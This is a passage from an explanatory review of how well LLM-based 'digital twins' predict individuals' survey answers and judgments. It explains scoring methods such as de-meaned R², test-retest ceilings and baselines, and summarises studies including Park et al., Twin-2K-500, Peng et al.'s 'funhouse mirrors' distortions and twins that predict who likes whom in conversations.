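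A twin can get better at telling people apart without becoming more accurate. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that sees only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while one that sees their full records might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, so the two models are equally accurate, but only the second ranks the two people correctly.

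Researchers usually average correlations over many people or questions, often using Fisher's transformation. They convert each correlation to *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)], average the *z* values and convert the result back to a correlation. This gives extra weight to very high correlations. For 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.5 and Fisher's is 0.66, so readers need to know which method a study used.

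### Removing the item means

Ahn and colleagues combine all the people and questions in one score that gives no credit for the item means. They subtract the average human answer to each question, *m*ᵢ, from both the answers and the predictions:

*d*ₚᵢ = *x*ₚᵢ − *m*ᵢ and *h*ₚᵢ = *g*ₚᵢ − *m*ᵢ

De-meaned *R*² = [correlation between *d*ₚᵢ and *h*ₚᵢ over all people and questions]²

Nadia's three answers become 10, 10 and −10, the differences between her answers and her neighbours'. Predictor A's predictions all become zero, so it explains none of the differences between people. Predictor B's predictions for Nadia become 20, 20 and 0, each 10 above her actual value, and its de-meaned *R*² is 100 per cent.

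We can check whether such a score depends on the individuals by matching the predictions with the wrong people. Suppose we move Predictor B's predictions up one row in the table, so that Tom gets Priya's, Priya gets Nadia's, Nadia gets Omar's and Omar gets Tom's.

| Score | Predictor A | Predictor B | Predictor B, wrong people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% | 88% |
| Correlation across questions, average of four people | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
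| Correlation across people, average of three questions | none, counted as 0 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| De-meaned *R*² | none, counted as 0 | 100% | 3% |

Shuffling the predictions among people barely changes the top two scores but greatly worsens the bottom two. It also leaves each question's average prediction and the spread of the predictions unchanged. As Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, a set of synthetic answers could therefore reproduce a population's answers and its response to an experiment while containing no information about who gave which answer. They add that, conversely, predictions that are all too high may still rank people correctly, and a small sample of real answers is enough to correct the shift.

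De-meaned *R*² squares the correlation, so a model that got every difference backwards, rating Nadia below average wherever she is above it, would also score 100 per cent. It also ignores the overall size of the differences, so a model could shrink them all to a tenth without changing its score.

De-meaned *R*² penalises errors that vary between questions. Suppose a model adds 10 points to every answer about buses, subtracts 10 from every answer about tax and gets the high street right. It still ranks everyone correctly on every question, but its de-meaned *R*² is only 43 per cent. Ahn and colleagues also report a version that subtracts the model's own average for each question from its predictions, which would give this model 100 per cent. The first version is better for a researcher who has no real answers with which to correct the model, and the second is better for one who only wants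 to know whether the model can rank people.

### Four parts of an answer

Even the best possible model wouldn't usually reach a de-meaned *R*² of 100 per cent, because part of each answer is unpredictable. We can split an answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + general tendency + reaction to this question + noise

The *general tendency* is how far a person's ratings are above or below average across all the questions. The *reaction* is a lasting difference on a particular question that the general tendency doesn't explain. *Noise* is the part of an answer that would change if we asked again. Ahn and colleagues call the general tendency the person signal and the reaction the person-by-item signal, and together these make up the *stable signal*.

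Nadia's answers are 10 above, 10 above and 10 below the item means, so her general tendency is about +3.3. Her answer on the high street is then

40 = 50 + 3.3 − 13.3

The −13.3 could be a reaction, caused by her mother's walk from the car park. It could also be noise, if she was annoyed that morning or misread the question. We can't tell from one answer. Asking about other proposals wouldn't help, since each new question brings its own reaction and noise. We have to ask about the high street again. If she says 41 a month later, the −13.3 was probably a reaction. If she says 56, much of it was probably noise.

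Researchers do this for a whole group at once by subtracting the item means and measuring how strongly pairs of answers vary together, which statisticians call *covariance*. For example, the answers in a large survey might have a variance of 100 around their item means, and a covariance of 70 between people's answers to the same question on two occasions. The general tendencies and reactions are both stable, so together they account for 70, and noise accounts for the other 30. If the covariance between answers to different questions on different occasions is 20, the general tendencies account for 20, because only they carry over from one question to another, and the reactions account for the remaining 50.

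Almost any set of past answers is enough to predict that someone gives high ratings. To predict a reaction, a twin needs something related to the question, such as Nadia's messages about lifts to the pharmacy. This matters because reactions made up most of the stable signal in the repeated answers that Ahn and colleagues analysed.

It also gives the score a proper ceiling. In the imaginary survey, people's answers on the two occasions have a correlation of 70/100, or 0.7. As with the personality questionnaires, even a perfect model can't predict the noise, so its correlation with the answers would be √0.7, or about 0.84. The highest possible de-meaned *R*² is the square of that, 70 per cent, which equals the test-retest correlation.

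A person's own earlier answer falls short of this ceiling because it also contains noise. It correlates with the later answer at 0.7, so it explains only 49 per cent of the variance. Dividing the perfect model's correlation of 0.84 by the person's own 0.70 gives a normalized score of 1.2. Normalized scores can therefore exceed 1, and a model that scores 1 could still miss much of what is stable about the person.

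If the interval between the two occasions is too short, people remember their answers and seem more consistent than they are. If it is too long, some of them change their minds, and the calculation counts the change as noise. Park and colleagues waited two weeks, and the median interval in Twin-2K-500 was about four weeks.

### What a fair report should contain

The right score depends on the claim. A company that wants to know the average rating of a new product needs accurate item means. A pollster who wants to know how many people feel strongly also needs the predictions to vary as much as real answers do. The pollster can check this by dividing the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the answers. This ratio is 0 for Predictor A and 1 for Predictor B. Only a claim to predict particular people requires *individual fidelity*, meaning that the model predicts how each person differs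 from the average.

A report that claims a model can predict a specific person's answers should give the correlation across people for each question, including its sign, or the de-meaned *R*² with the sign of the underlying correlation. It should also give the ceiling estimated from people's repeated answers to the same questions. If it also reports accuracy, it should include the scores for random guessing and for predicting each question's mean answer, or its most common answer if the options have no order. Without these baselines, a reader can learn very little from an accuracy of 75 per cent.

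The report should also include the same model's scores when it is given no information about the person and when it is given only demographic facts. Peng and colleagues tested both. If Nadia's twin predicts her answers no better than a twin told only her age, sex, income and politics, her 500 answers have not improved the predictions. Reassigning the predictions to other people, as in the table above, is another easy check. Ahn and colleagues did this 10,000 times to see what scores chance alone would produce.

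Readers also need to know what information the persona contained. If it includes Nadia's opinion of pedestrian streets, the twin can look up her view of the high street, which is much easier than predicting it. Park and colleagues searched for survey questions that nearly repeated their interview questions and removed them from the test.

The results should be broken down by topic, since a few easy questions can produce a good average. The margins of error should reflect the number of people as well as the number of answers, because a hundred answers from Nadia provide a lot of evidence about how well a model predicts Nadia but very little about how well it would predict Tom.

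## Predicting answers from interviews and questionnaires

Researchers who want to predict someone's answers can interview the person for two hours or ask them 500 questions, instead of relying on the person's existing writing. They can then test the person's digital twin on questions whose answers it hasn't seen.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults, roughly representative of the country, and paid each $60 for a first session. The session began with a spoken interview of about two hours. Participants knew that the interviewer was an AI program. It followed a script that sociologists had written for an earlier project, asked people for their life stories and their views on issues such as policing, and improvised follow-up questions. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words.

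The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and living conditions. They also filled in a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

To make a twin, the researchers put the whole transcript in the prompt and told the model to answer as that person. In the first version of the paper, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), the twins chose the same option as their human counterparts on 68.85 per cent of the survey questions. The participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the normalized accuracy of 85 per cent that later papers on twins often cite.

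In April 2026 the researchers revised the paper and retitled it *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. Its new abstract gave 83 per cent for interviews, 82 for surveys, 86 for both together and 74 for demographic facts alone. For the November 2026 version, they reran the twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added a baseline that always picks the most common answer to each question. The last column below divides the November accuracies by the participants' own 79.5 per cent.

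| Information in the prompt | 2024, share of own consistency | April 2026, share of own consistency | November 2026, accuracy | November 2026, share of own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 85% | 83% | 69.4% | 87% |
| Survey answers | 76% | 82% | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | not tested | 86% | 72.8% | 92% |
| Demographic facts | 71% | 74% | 60.4% | 76% |
| None; always the most common answer | not given | not given | 59.3% | 75% |

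Always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the participant, scores 75 per cent on the normalized scale (bottom row), so a twin's 85 or 87 per cent is an improvement of 10 or 12 points. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, 20.2 points of accuracy, a twin closes. Demographic facts close 1.1 of those points, or about 5 per cent. The interview closes half of the gap, and the interview and survey answers together close two thirds. The twins therefore learned a good deal about the individuals, though much less than 87 or 92 per cent suggests.

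The 2024 version also concluded that models learn more about a person from interviews than from surveys, but after the revisions the two score almost the same. In 2024 the researchers hid from the survey twins every answer in the same category as the question, and tested only 100 people. In the later test they removed only the questions being asked, so a twin predicting one attitude could usually see the person's answers about related ones.

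### What a model takes from an interview

The interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and grounds for inferring the answers to another four in ten. In Park and colleagues' example, a participant mentions being enrolled at school. Nobody asked whether the participant had a supervisor at work, but a model can guess that a full-time student probably doesn't have a job. The researchers had already dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question.

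The person's way of speaking contributed very little to accuracy. When the researchers turned the transcripts into bullet points, which kept the facts but removed the participants' own language, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 68.7 per cent. Randomly deleting 80 per cent of each transcript lowered accuracy by only 2.3 points, so most of the useful information seems to come up more than once.

The twins also predicted personality better from richer records. On the five-point scale for Big Five traits, twins given demographic facts were off by 0.65 points, the same error as guessing the sample average for everyone. Twins given both interview and survey answers were off by 0.47. When the participants themselves answered again, their scores differed from their earlier ones by 0.30.

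The same twins' correlations look much better. Twins given only demographic facts reached 0.73, although their error was no smaller than that of guessing the average. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's team calculates correlations across questions for each participant. A twin can do well on that measure by giving a typical American's answers.

The interviews made no difference on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, guessing the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and all five kinds of twin were off by 0.27 to 0.29. People who repeated the games differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The twins tended to choose what would earn the most money, which many people don't do. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview reveals what people think they value but not how they behave when generosity costs them money. Nadia, for example, might sincerely say that she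 cares about her neighbours and still keep the money.

Outsiders can't repeat the main step of this work because the researchers haven't released the interviews, though they share the survey answers and the twins' predictions with academics. Three of the researchers co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it. The team collected the data and ran the first analyses before Simile was founded, and made the revisions afterwards. Simile raised $100 million in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026).

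### Five hundred questions

Most independent tests of twins use Twin-2K-500 because it is open to anyone. Toubia and colleagues collected the data in early 2025 by surveying Americans in four waves over about a month. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first wave, 2,058 completed all four. Those who finished spent nearly two and a half hours on the surveys and earned $37 each.

The first three waves covered 500 questions. Of these, 14 asked for demographic facts, 279 came from personality tests, 85 tested reasoning and knowledge, and 34 measured economic preferences such as patience and willingness to take risks. Another 48 came from classic experiments on biases in judgment, and 40 asked whether the participant would buy a particular product, such as a pack of fruit juice, at a given price. The fourth wave repeated the bias and shopping questions. The twins had to predict the answers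 to these 88 from the rest.

The twins reached an accuracy of about 72 per cent, or 88 per cent of the participants' own consistency, and reproduced about half of the experimental effects found in the human data. Ahn and colleagues redid the calculation and added an item-mean baseline, which predicts that each person will give the other participants' average answer. This baseline scored 75.6 per cent, better than the twins' 72.7 per cent. Participants answering the same questions again scored 81.6 per cent.

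### Nineteen new studies

Classic experiments are also a poor test, because a model has probably read about them. Peng and colleagues, a group of 23 researchers including some of the creators of Twin-2K-500, therefore invited the same participants back for 19 new studies. Each researcher could contribute questions from their own field. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely people were to share an article, apply for a job or accept an algorithm's hiring decision. 1,784 people took part. Each person's twin answered the same questions, with the person's complete record from the earlier survey, about 128,000 characters, in its prompt.

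| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Complete record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Participants' consistency with their own earlier answers on Twin-2K-500 was 0.817, but they answered the new questions only once, so we don't know how consistent they would be on those. The model given no information about the participants has a correlation above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question.

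The complete record raised accuracy by 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 over one given 14 facts. It was more useful for telling people apart, raising the correlation by about a third over the demographic twins. The correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also calculated that an ordinary machine learning program would need the answers of about 180 participants to match a twin, which needs none. That is an advantage for a researcher with a new question and no data, although a correlation of 0.197 explains only about 4 per cent of the variance.

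Twins are also a cheap but crude way to estimate averages. On a typical outcome, the twins' average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers estimate that the average of ten randomly sampled people would be about as far off.

Changing other settings made little difference. The best version, GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off, reached a correlation of 0.232. GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro did no better, nor did Centaur, a model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments. A summary one-tenth as long as the full record worked about as well.

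### Why more information didn't make the twins more accurate

The record improved the ranking of people and left accuracy where it was. A short calculation shows why. Suppose that a twin's predictions for a question have the right average. Let *r* be their correlation with the real answers, and let *k* be the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the answers. Then

average squared error / variance of the answers = 1 + *k*² − 2*rk*

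Predicting the average for everyone makes *k* zero and the error 1. In the 19 studies, the correlation *r* was about 0.2, and Ahn and colleagues found that the predictions typically had 0.63 times the spread of human answers (*k* = 0.63). The formula then gives 1 + 0.40 − 0.25 = 1.15, an error 15 per cent larger than from predicting the average. With *r* at 0.2, the smallest possible error is 0.96, when *k* is also 0.2.

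These twins overstate the differences between people. When they predict that Nadia's answer will be well above her neighbour's, they are right slightly more often than they are wrong, but the predicted differences are about three times too large for such weak evidence. A builder who had some real answers to a question could reduce the error by shrinking the predictions towards the average.

But Peng and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that the twins' answers vary too little. They varied less than people's in 154 of 164 outcomes, which matters to anyone who wants a simulated population with as many enthusiasts and objectors as the real one. Both criticisms are fair. The best guesses about individuals always vary less than the individuals do, so a set of twins can't be ideal for both predicting individuals and matching the population's spread unless it predicts everyone almost perfectly.

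### Five distortions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., *Science Advances*, 2026) describes five ways the twins misrepresent people.

They call one of these insufficient individuation. It includes the narrow spread and the twins' closeness to the model's default answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of twins with a complete record differed on average by 0.252 from those of their human counterparts, but by only 0.175 from those of a model that knew nothing about the person. This comparison is slightly biased against the twins, since human answers contain noise that no model could match, but the gap is large.

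Stereotyping is a similar problem. The twins with a complete record differed from those with 14 demographic facts by only 0.132, so the other 486 answers changed the twins relatively little. The press release on Scimex describes this as answering like an average woman rather than an individual one. Nadia's twin might answer as a typical woman of her age and politics would.

The twins also showed representation bias. They were more accurate for people with more education or higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views or moderate religious attendance. A company that tested its twins only on graduates would overestimate how well they work for other people.

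The twins' ideological bias took the form of a positive outlook. They were more likely than the real participants to answer that people are fair and trustworthy, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They expressed less worry about targeted advertising and more comfort with algorithmic hiring, and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. But when rating creativity, they marked ideas down for coming from humans.

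The last distortion is hyper-rationality, or knowing and reasoning too well. The twins answered factual questions perfectly where real people made mistakes. They also showed some common biases in famous experiments but not in new ones. For example, most people tend to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins did this strongly in a well-known experiment, probably because the result was in the model's training data, but not in a newly designed one.

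Park and colleagues ran similar checks on their own twins in November 2026. Twins given only demographic facts behaved much as Peng and colleagues had described, agreeing with a generic model 75 per cent of the time and with the person they were meant to represent 61 per cent of the time. Twins given the interview and survey answers agreed with the generic model 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype of that person.

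The additional information reduced most of the other distortions but removed none. Across eight measures, it closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between the demographic twins and real people. The spread of the answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human spread. In five experiments, the demographic twins exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2 and the better-informed twins by 4.9, so a researcher who used the better-informed twins to plan an experiment would still recruit far too few people. Hyper-rationality in the economic games didn't improve.

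### How much of the individual the twins recover

Park and colleagues' tests don't measure how much of what is distinctive about a person a twin can capture. Ahn and colleagues estimated this by removing each item's mean and scoring only the differences between people. They used predictions from four sources: Peng and colleagues' new studies, Twin-2K-500, four attitude questions from a 2016 American election survey, and SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments.

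| Data | Accuracy of the twins | Accuracy of the item mean | Variance of individual differences explained by the twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 new studies | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| Election survey | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The twins did worse than the item mean in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. But when the researchers matched each twin's predictions in the new studies to a different person, the explained variance fell from 4.4 per cent to almost nothing, so the 4.4 per cent does come from the individuals' own records.

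Ahn and colleagues used the repeated answers in Twin-2K-500 to work out how much of the variance in individual differences could be explained. About 61 per cent was stable over four weeks, and the remaining 39 per cent was noise. Of the stable variance, people's reactions to particular questions accounted for 54.8 percentage points and a general tendency to give high or low ratings for 6.4.

The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the reactions. A participant's own answer from four weeks earlier recovered 58 per cent of the reactions. Nadia's old answer about the high street would therefore be nearly six times as informative about her reaction as a twin that had read 412 of her other answers, although a twin is mainly useful when we don't have her old answer.

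The records seem to contain more predictive information than the twins use. Ahn and colleagues fitted ridge regression, a standard statistical model, to the same records and to other participants' answers to the same question. It explained 9.0 per cent of the individual differences in the new studies and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, while the twins explained 4.4 and 5.3 per cent. The comparison favours the regression, because the twins had no answers from anyone to the question being asked. But it shows that part of the failure comes from how language models use a record. Even the regression, the best of these methods, fell far short of 61 per cent.

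Fine-tuning on human answers made the twins worse at this task. In the new studies, a GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had trained on participants' earlier answers gave more varied predictions, with 93 per cent of the human spread instead of 63. But the share of variance in people's reactions that it recovered dropped from 4.3 to 1.7 points. On Twin-2K-500, a fine-tuned smaller model dropped from 5.7 to 0.5. The extra variety had little to do with who was answering, so comparing only the spread of answers would have made these models look like an improvement.

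Testing a model on studies it was trained on can overstate how well it predicts individual differences. One model, fine-tuned on 170 of the SocSci210 experiments, explained 7.6 per cent of individual differences in those experiments but 0.7 per cent in 40 others. A model without this training explained 1.8 per cent in the same 40.

### Why the results don't contradict each other

Park and colleagues report twins that predict people's answers about 87 per cent as accurately as people reproduce their own, while Ahn and colleagues report twins that explain 2 to 11 per cent of individual differences. Much of this contrast comes from how the studies score the twins. Their accuracies are fairly close, but in both, part of the accuracy comes from predicting what most people would say. Ahn and colleagues' score is low because it excludes that part.

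Differences in scoring can't fully explain why Park and colleagues' twins beat the most common answer by 10 to 13 points while the twins that Ahn and colleagues examined did worse than the item mean. The questions probably account for much of the gap. The General Social Survey covers jobs, religion, class and long-standing opinions, and a two-hour interview about someone's life reveals a lot about these. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as a specific article or job advertisement, about which a personality questionnaire reveals little. Park and colleagues' twins also did no better than the average in the economic games, which tested choices in specific situations.

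The survey twins had another advantage in the General Social Survey because their prompt contained answers to neighbouring questions in the same survey, which Park and colleagues describe as like predicting like. The newer model may also have helped, but it is unlikely to be the main reason, since Peng and colleagues tried several models and found little benefit.

### Attempts to build better twins

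Kinzinger and Hartmann made twins using the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has interviewed households since 1984 and was not designed for this purpose. They gave three freely downloadable models up to 766 of the answers that each of 500 participants had given in 2023, then tested the models on 183 other questions. The highest accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the highest correlation was 0.59, three times as high as in Peng and colleagues' studies.

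Averaged over all the models and settings, the correlation was about 0.22 higher when the models saw all of a person's answers than when they saw only demographic facts, although accuracy rose by only 5 points. Kinzinger and Hartmann expected the questions with the most varied answers to be the most informative, but the same number of randomly chosen questions worked equally well. The models were also more accurate when they saw the original questions and answers than when they saw summaries.

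The researchers picked the 183 test questions at random from the same survey as the other questions. Many concern someone's home, work, income or history of migration, and a twin given 100 facts about a household can probably predict another. This is more like filling gaps in a form than predicting a new opinion. Kinzinger and Hartmann compared their twins with a model given no information about the person, which scored 65 to 66 per cent. Ahn and colleagues note that they did not compare the twins with the average answer to each question.

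Another approach is to tell the model which answers matter. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) did this for the 40 shopping questions in Twin-2K-500. They had a language model suggest traits that might affect buying decisions, find each participant's answers about those traits, and test whether adding them improved its predictions. Two traits passed the test: whether people restrain their spending and whether they avoid common brands. The model then received the answers to the seven survey questions about these traits, with a written rule for when to use them, instead of the full record.

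The researchers developed the rule on 20 people and 20 products and tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products. The twins predicted 57 per cent of purchase decisions correctly with the full record and 62 per cent with the seven answers. When the same people were asked again, the twins matched 56 and 63 per cent of their new decisions. Larger models given the full record did no better than the small one given the seven answers. This suggests that selecting evidence matters, and the rule lets a reader see why a twin predicted a purchase. But tossing a coin would be right 50 per cent of the time, and people repeated their own decisions 85 per cent of the time.

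A more general version of the idea produced a smaller gain. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) rewrote the records of 100 participants as three profiles, covering who each person is, how they make decisions and what they value. Compared with using the full record, this raised accuracy by 1.27 points on one small model and 1.19 on another. The values profile supplied nearly all of the gain, mostly on the shopping questions, and letting the model infer more about the person had no detectable effect. The shopping questions made up a third of the score, and when the researchers weighted all 17 tasks equally, only one of the two overall gains remained statistically significant.

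Fine-tuning has also worked in one case. Park and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on their participants' responses. With interviews and surveys as input, it reached 75.2 per cent on the General Social Survey, against 72.8 for Claude Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning, and it had fewer of the distortions. This seems to conflict with Ahn and colleagues' findings, but Park and colleagues trained on the kinds of question they later tested, and they caution that fine-tuning can harm performance on other kinds. In the economic games, their trained model predicted the same answer for almost everyone.

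### Questions that twins predict better

The average results hide large differences between questions. Ahn and colleagues separately analysed ten questions in Twin-2K-500 that asked whether participants supported particular policies. People's stable, distinctive reactions accounted for a similar share of the variance on these questions (56 per cent) as on the other 29 (50 per cent). But the twins recovered 13.4 percentage points of this variance on the policy questions, or about a quarter of it, and only 0.4 points on the others. The best result in the four datasets also came from political attitudes, in the election survey.

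The likely reason is that a model can infer something about a person's views on most policies from a record that includes their party, ideology and religion. Ahn and colleagues say they can't tell whether twins do badly on other questions because the record lacks the relevant information or because the model fails to use it.

Peng and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with lower correlations in politics than elsewhere. Their political questions were different, however. One study asked how participants felt about people who donate to both parties, which is hard to predict from a participant's own party. Their twins did better on reasoning tasks, attitudes to technology, and social topics such as conflict and personality. They did worse on questions people might be embarrassed to answer honestly, because the twins tended to give the respectable answer.

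The high street closure is a policy question, the kind that twins predict best. But a twin given someone's politics tends to predict all of that person's other opinions from their politics. In Park and colleagues' data, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.57 for twins given demographic facts, and 0.38 for twins given interviews and surveys. Nadia may vote for a party that wants fewer cars in town, and a twin given only her questionnaire would probably predict that she welcomes the closure. In a two-hour interview about her life, she would very likely mention her mother, and a twin given that interview could take her mother into account.

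## Predicting judgments from a person's own writing and past choices

Only a few studies predict a person's judgment from their own words or earlier decisions and compare it with the one they really made. The large tests of accuracy rely on interviews and questionnaires that researchers collected for the purpose. Messages are a more widely available source, since nearly everyone has left some and very few people have given a researcher a two-hour interview about their life. But most studies of private archives ask whether readers take the imitation for the person. The Dennett experiment and the opinion questions in the Individual Turing Test come closer to testing judgment, but they also measured recognition.

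### Picking the reply a person really wrote

Du and colleagues built one part of TwinVoice from Chinese microblogs. The model reads about 15 of a user's earlier posts and a new post by someone else, then chooses which of four replies the user wrote. The other three are replies by other people to similar posts. A second part does the same with messages from the chat app Telegram, and a third uses characters from novels.

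Over the three parts, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 47.5 per cent, GPT-5 scored 71.2 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 76.2 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. On a smaller set of questions that human judges also answered, GPT-5 scored 60 per cent and the judges' majority vote scored 66 per cent.

A model can pass this test by matching a person's writing style, without predicting their opinions. If Nadia tends to begin with "honestly" and leave out full stops, and one of four replies about the high street does the same, it is probably hers, whichever side it takes. Du and colleagues label each question by the main ability it requires, and models did comparatively well on questions that mainly require consistency with the person's opinions. But the correct option in those questions is still in the person's own words, so a model could identify it by style.

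The microblog questions also leave out replies that were out of character. From 8,045 candidates, the researchers kept the 2,000 in which the real reply most clearly resembled the user's history, compared with the closest wrong option. This removes ambiguous questions, but it might also remove a case like Nadia opposing the closure after years of complaints about traffic.

### Twins that meet strangers for their owners

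Ye and colleagues tested judgment more directly in November 2026. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video calls between strangers, each at least 25 minutes long. After each call, the two people rated how much they liked each other from 1 to 7. The researchers set aside 355 calls involving 710 people and built each person's twin only from that person's other calls. The two twins in each pair then had four conversations, and after each one the model rated the partner on behalf of each twin's owner.

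The table shows the Spearman correlation between each predictor and the average of the two real ratings. This measure compares the order of the pairs, from least to most liking, rather than the ratings themselves.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the pair's real liking |
|---|---|
| Both people's questionnaires | 0.242 |
| Questionnaires and ratings from their other calls | 0.330 |
| The twins' conversation | 0.277 |
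| The real conversation, read by the same model | 0.321 |
| The twins' conversation, after fine-tuning on people's speech | 0.129 |
| The twins' conversation, with a steering vector for each person | 0.004 |
| The twins' conversation, with both | 0.094 |

The invented conversations were nearly as useful as the real ones, and the difference could be due to chance. The invented conversations also contained some information that the questionnaires and past ratings lacked. After the researchers removed what those could predict, the twins' conversations still correlated with real liking at 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the real calls. The correlation disappeared when the model read a conversation between some other pair's twins.

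To test how well the twins predicted one person's judgment of a call, rather than whether the call would go well, Ye and colleagues took the 223 pairs who had given each other unequal ratings and asked who had liked the other more. Even after reading the real call, the twins were right only 53 to 54 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Predictions based on the owners' ratings of earlier partners were right 56 per cent of the time.

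The twins also rated much more harshly than people, averaging 4.3 to 4.5 when the real average was 6.0. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt giving the owner's average past rating, the twins' average rose to 5.71 and their error nearly halved. But their correlation with their owners' ratings rose only from about 0.24 to 0.28, which was not statistically significant. When the sentence gave another person's average instead, the correlation fell to 0.005. The twins were largely repeating the number in the prompt instead of weighing it against the conversation.

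A simple statistical model combined the two kinds of information better. Ye and colleagues trained it on 574 other real calls to predict ratings from the twin's answers to seven questions about the call, the owner's questionnaire and the owner's past ratings. Adding the twin's answers raised the correlation with individual ratings from 0.204 to 0.260, although the confidence interval for the gain just includes zero. When predicting who liked whom more, the model was right about 61 per cent of the time with or without the twin's answers.

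Trying to make the twins talk more like their owners lowered accuracy, as the last three rows of the table show. But the experiment doesn't establish whether an accurate copy of someone's voice would help, because the methods damaged the conversations. The fine-tuned twins repeated whole sentences in about 70 per cent of calls, which the real speakers never did. The steered twins used a median of 18 words per turn, compared with 4 for people, and using a person's own steering vector did not improve predictions of that person's speech.

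The result is also limited because most people liked their partners, which left little variation to predict, and because each owner had only one to three past ratings. Success may depend on the kind of encounter too. In a pilot on negotiations, the model's reading of real talks had a correlation of 0.523 with how much the negotiators liked each other, compared with only 0.159 for its reading of the twins' talks.

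### Seven earlier ratings

Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, gave their twins more past judgments, all of the same kind. The data came from 301 American smokers aged 18 to 30, who each rated ten text messages designed to help people quit. Some messages suggested distractions from a craving, while others suggested accepting it and letting it pass. The smokers used five-point scales to rate each message's content, its help with cravings and its help with quitting. Each twin received one smoker's ratings of seven messages and predicted that smoker's ratings of the other three.

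The best twins, language models given a smoker's earlier ratings, matched the smoker's exact rating 49 per cent of the time for content, 45 per cent for cravings and 49 per cent for quitting. Without those earlier ratings, the same models never exceeded 39 per cent, even with 23 facts about the person, such as age, income and cigarettes per day. Conventional statistical models trained on such facts did no better. When the researchers merged the five rating options into three (negative, neutral and positive), the twins were right 66 to 75 per cent of the time.

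Han and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for lucky matches:

κ = (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For content, the best accuracy was 0.49, with a kappa of 0.24. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 0.33, so the twin achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over chance.

Part of the gain may come from learning each person's usual rating, since a smoker who rated seven messages "good" will probably rate the eighth "good" as well. None of the baselines just repeated that usual rating, so the study can't separate learning that someone rates generously from learning that they prefer messages about distraction to messages about acceptance. The twins may have picked up each smoker's general tendency and little of their reaction to each message.

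### Why earlier decisions help so much

Even a general tendency is useful, and a few earlier answers can reveal it. Suppose Nadia and her neighbours rate several council proposals, and after we subtract the item means, any two proposals' ratings correlate across people at *r*. The average of a person's ratings of *k* proposals then correlates with that person's rating of a new one at

*r*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

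If *r* is 0.2, the correlation with the new rating is 0.20 using one earlier rating, 0.36 using seven, and 0.45 using an unlimited number. Seven ratings explain about 13 per cent of the variance in the new one. Predicting it from a personality inferred from Facebook explained less than 1 per cent in the earlier calculation. After several ratings we know the person's general tendency fairly well, so further ratings add little.

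Earlier decisions have other advantages over ordinary writing. A decision shows how a person weighed the considerations against each other, whereas a message may mention only one of them. Nadia can complain about traffic for ten years without saying how much inconvenience to her mother she would accept to be rid of it. A rating is also on the same scale as the answer we want, so the model doesn't have to guess how strongly someone must feel to choose "very helpful".

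The decisions have to be relevant, though. Deng and colleagues predicted purchases better from seven well-chosen survey answers than from the whole record.

Nadia's messages show that her mother can't walk from the car park, but her ratings of seven proposals about parks and libraries don't. Personal writing could be most useful for predicting reactions to particular questions that can't be predicted from a person's other ratings, but none of these studies tests that.

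### What an unconscious patient would want

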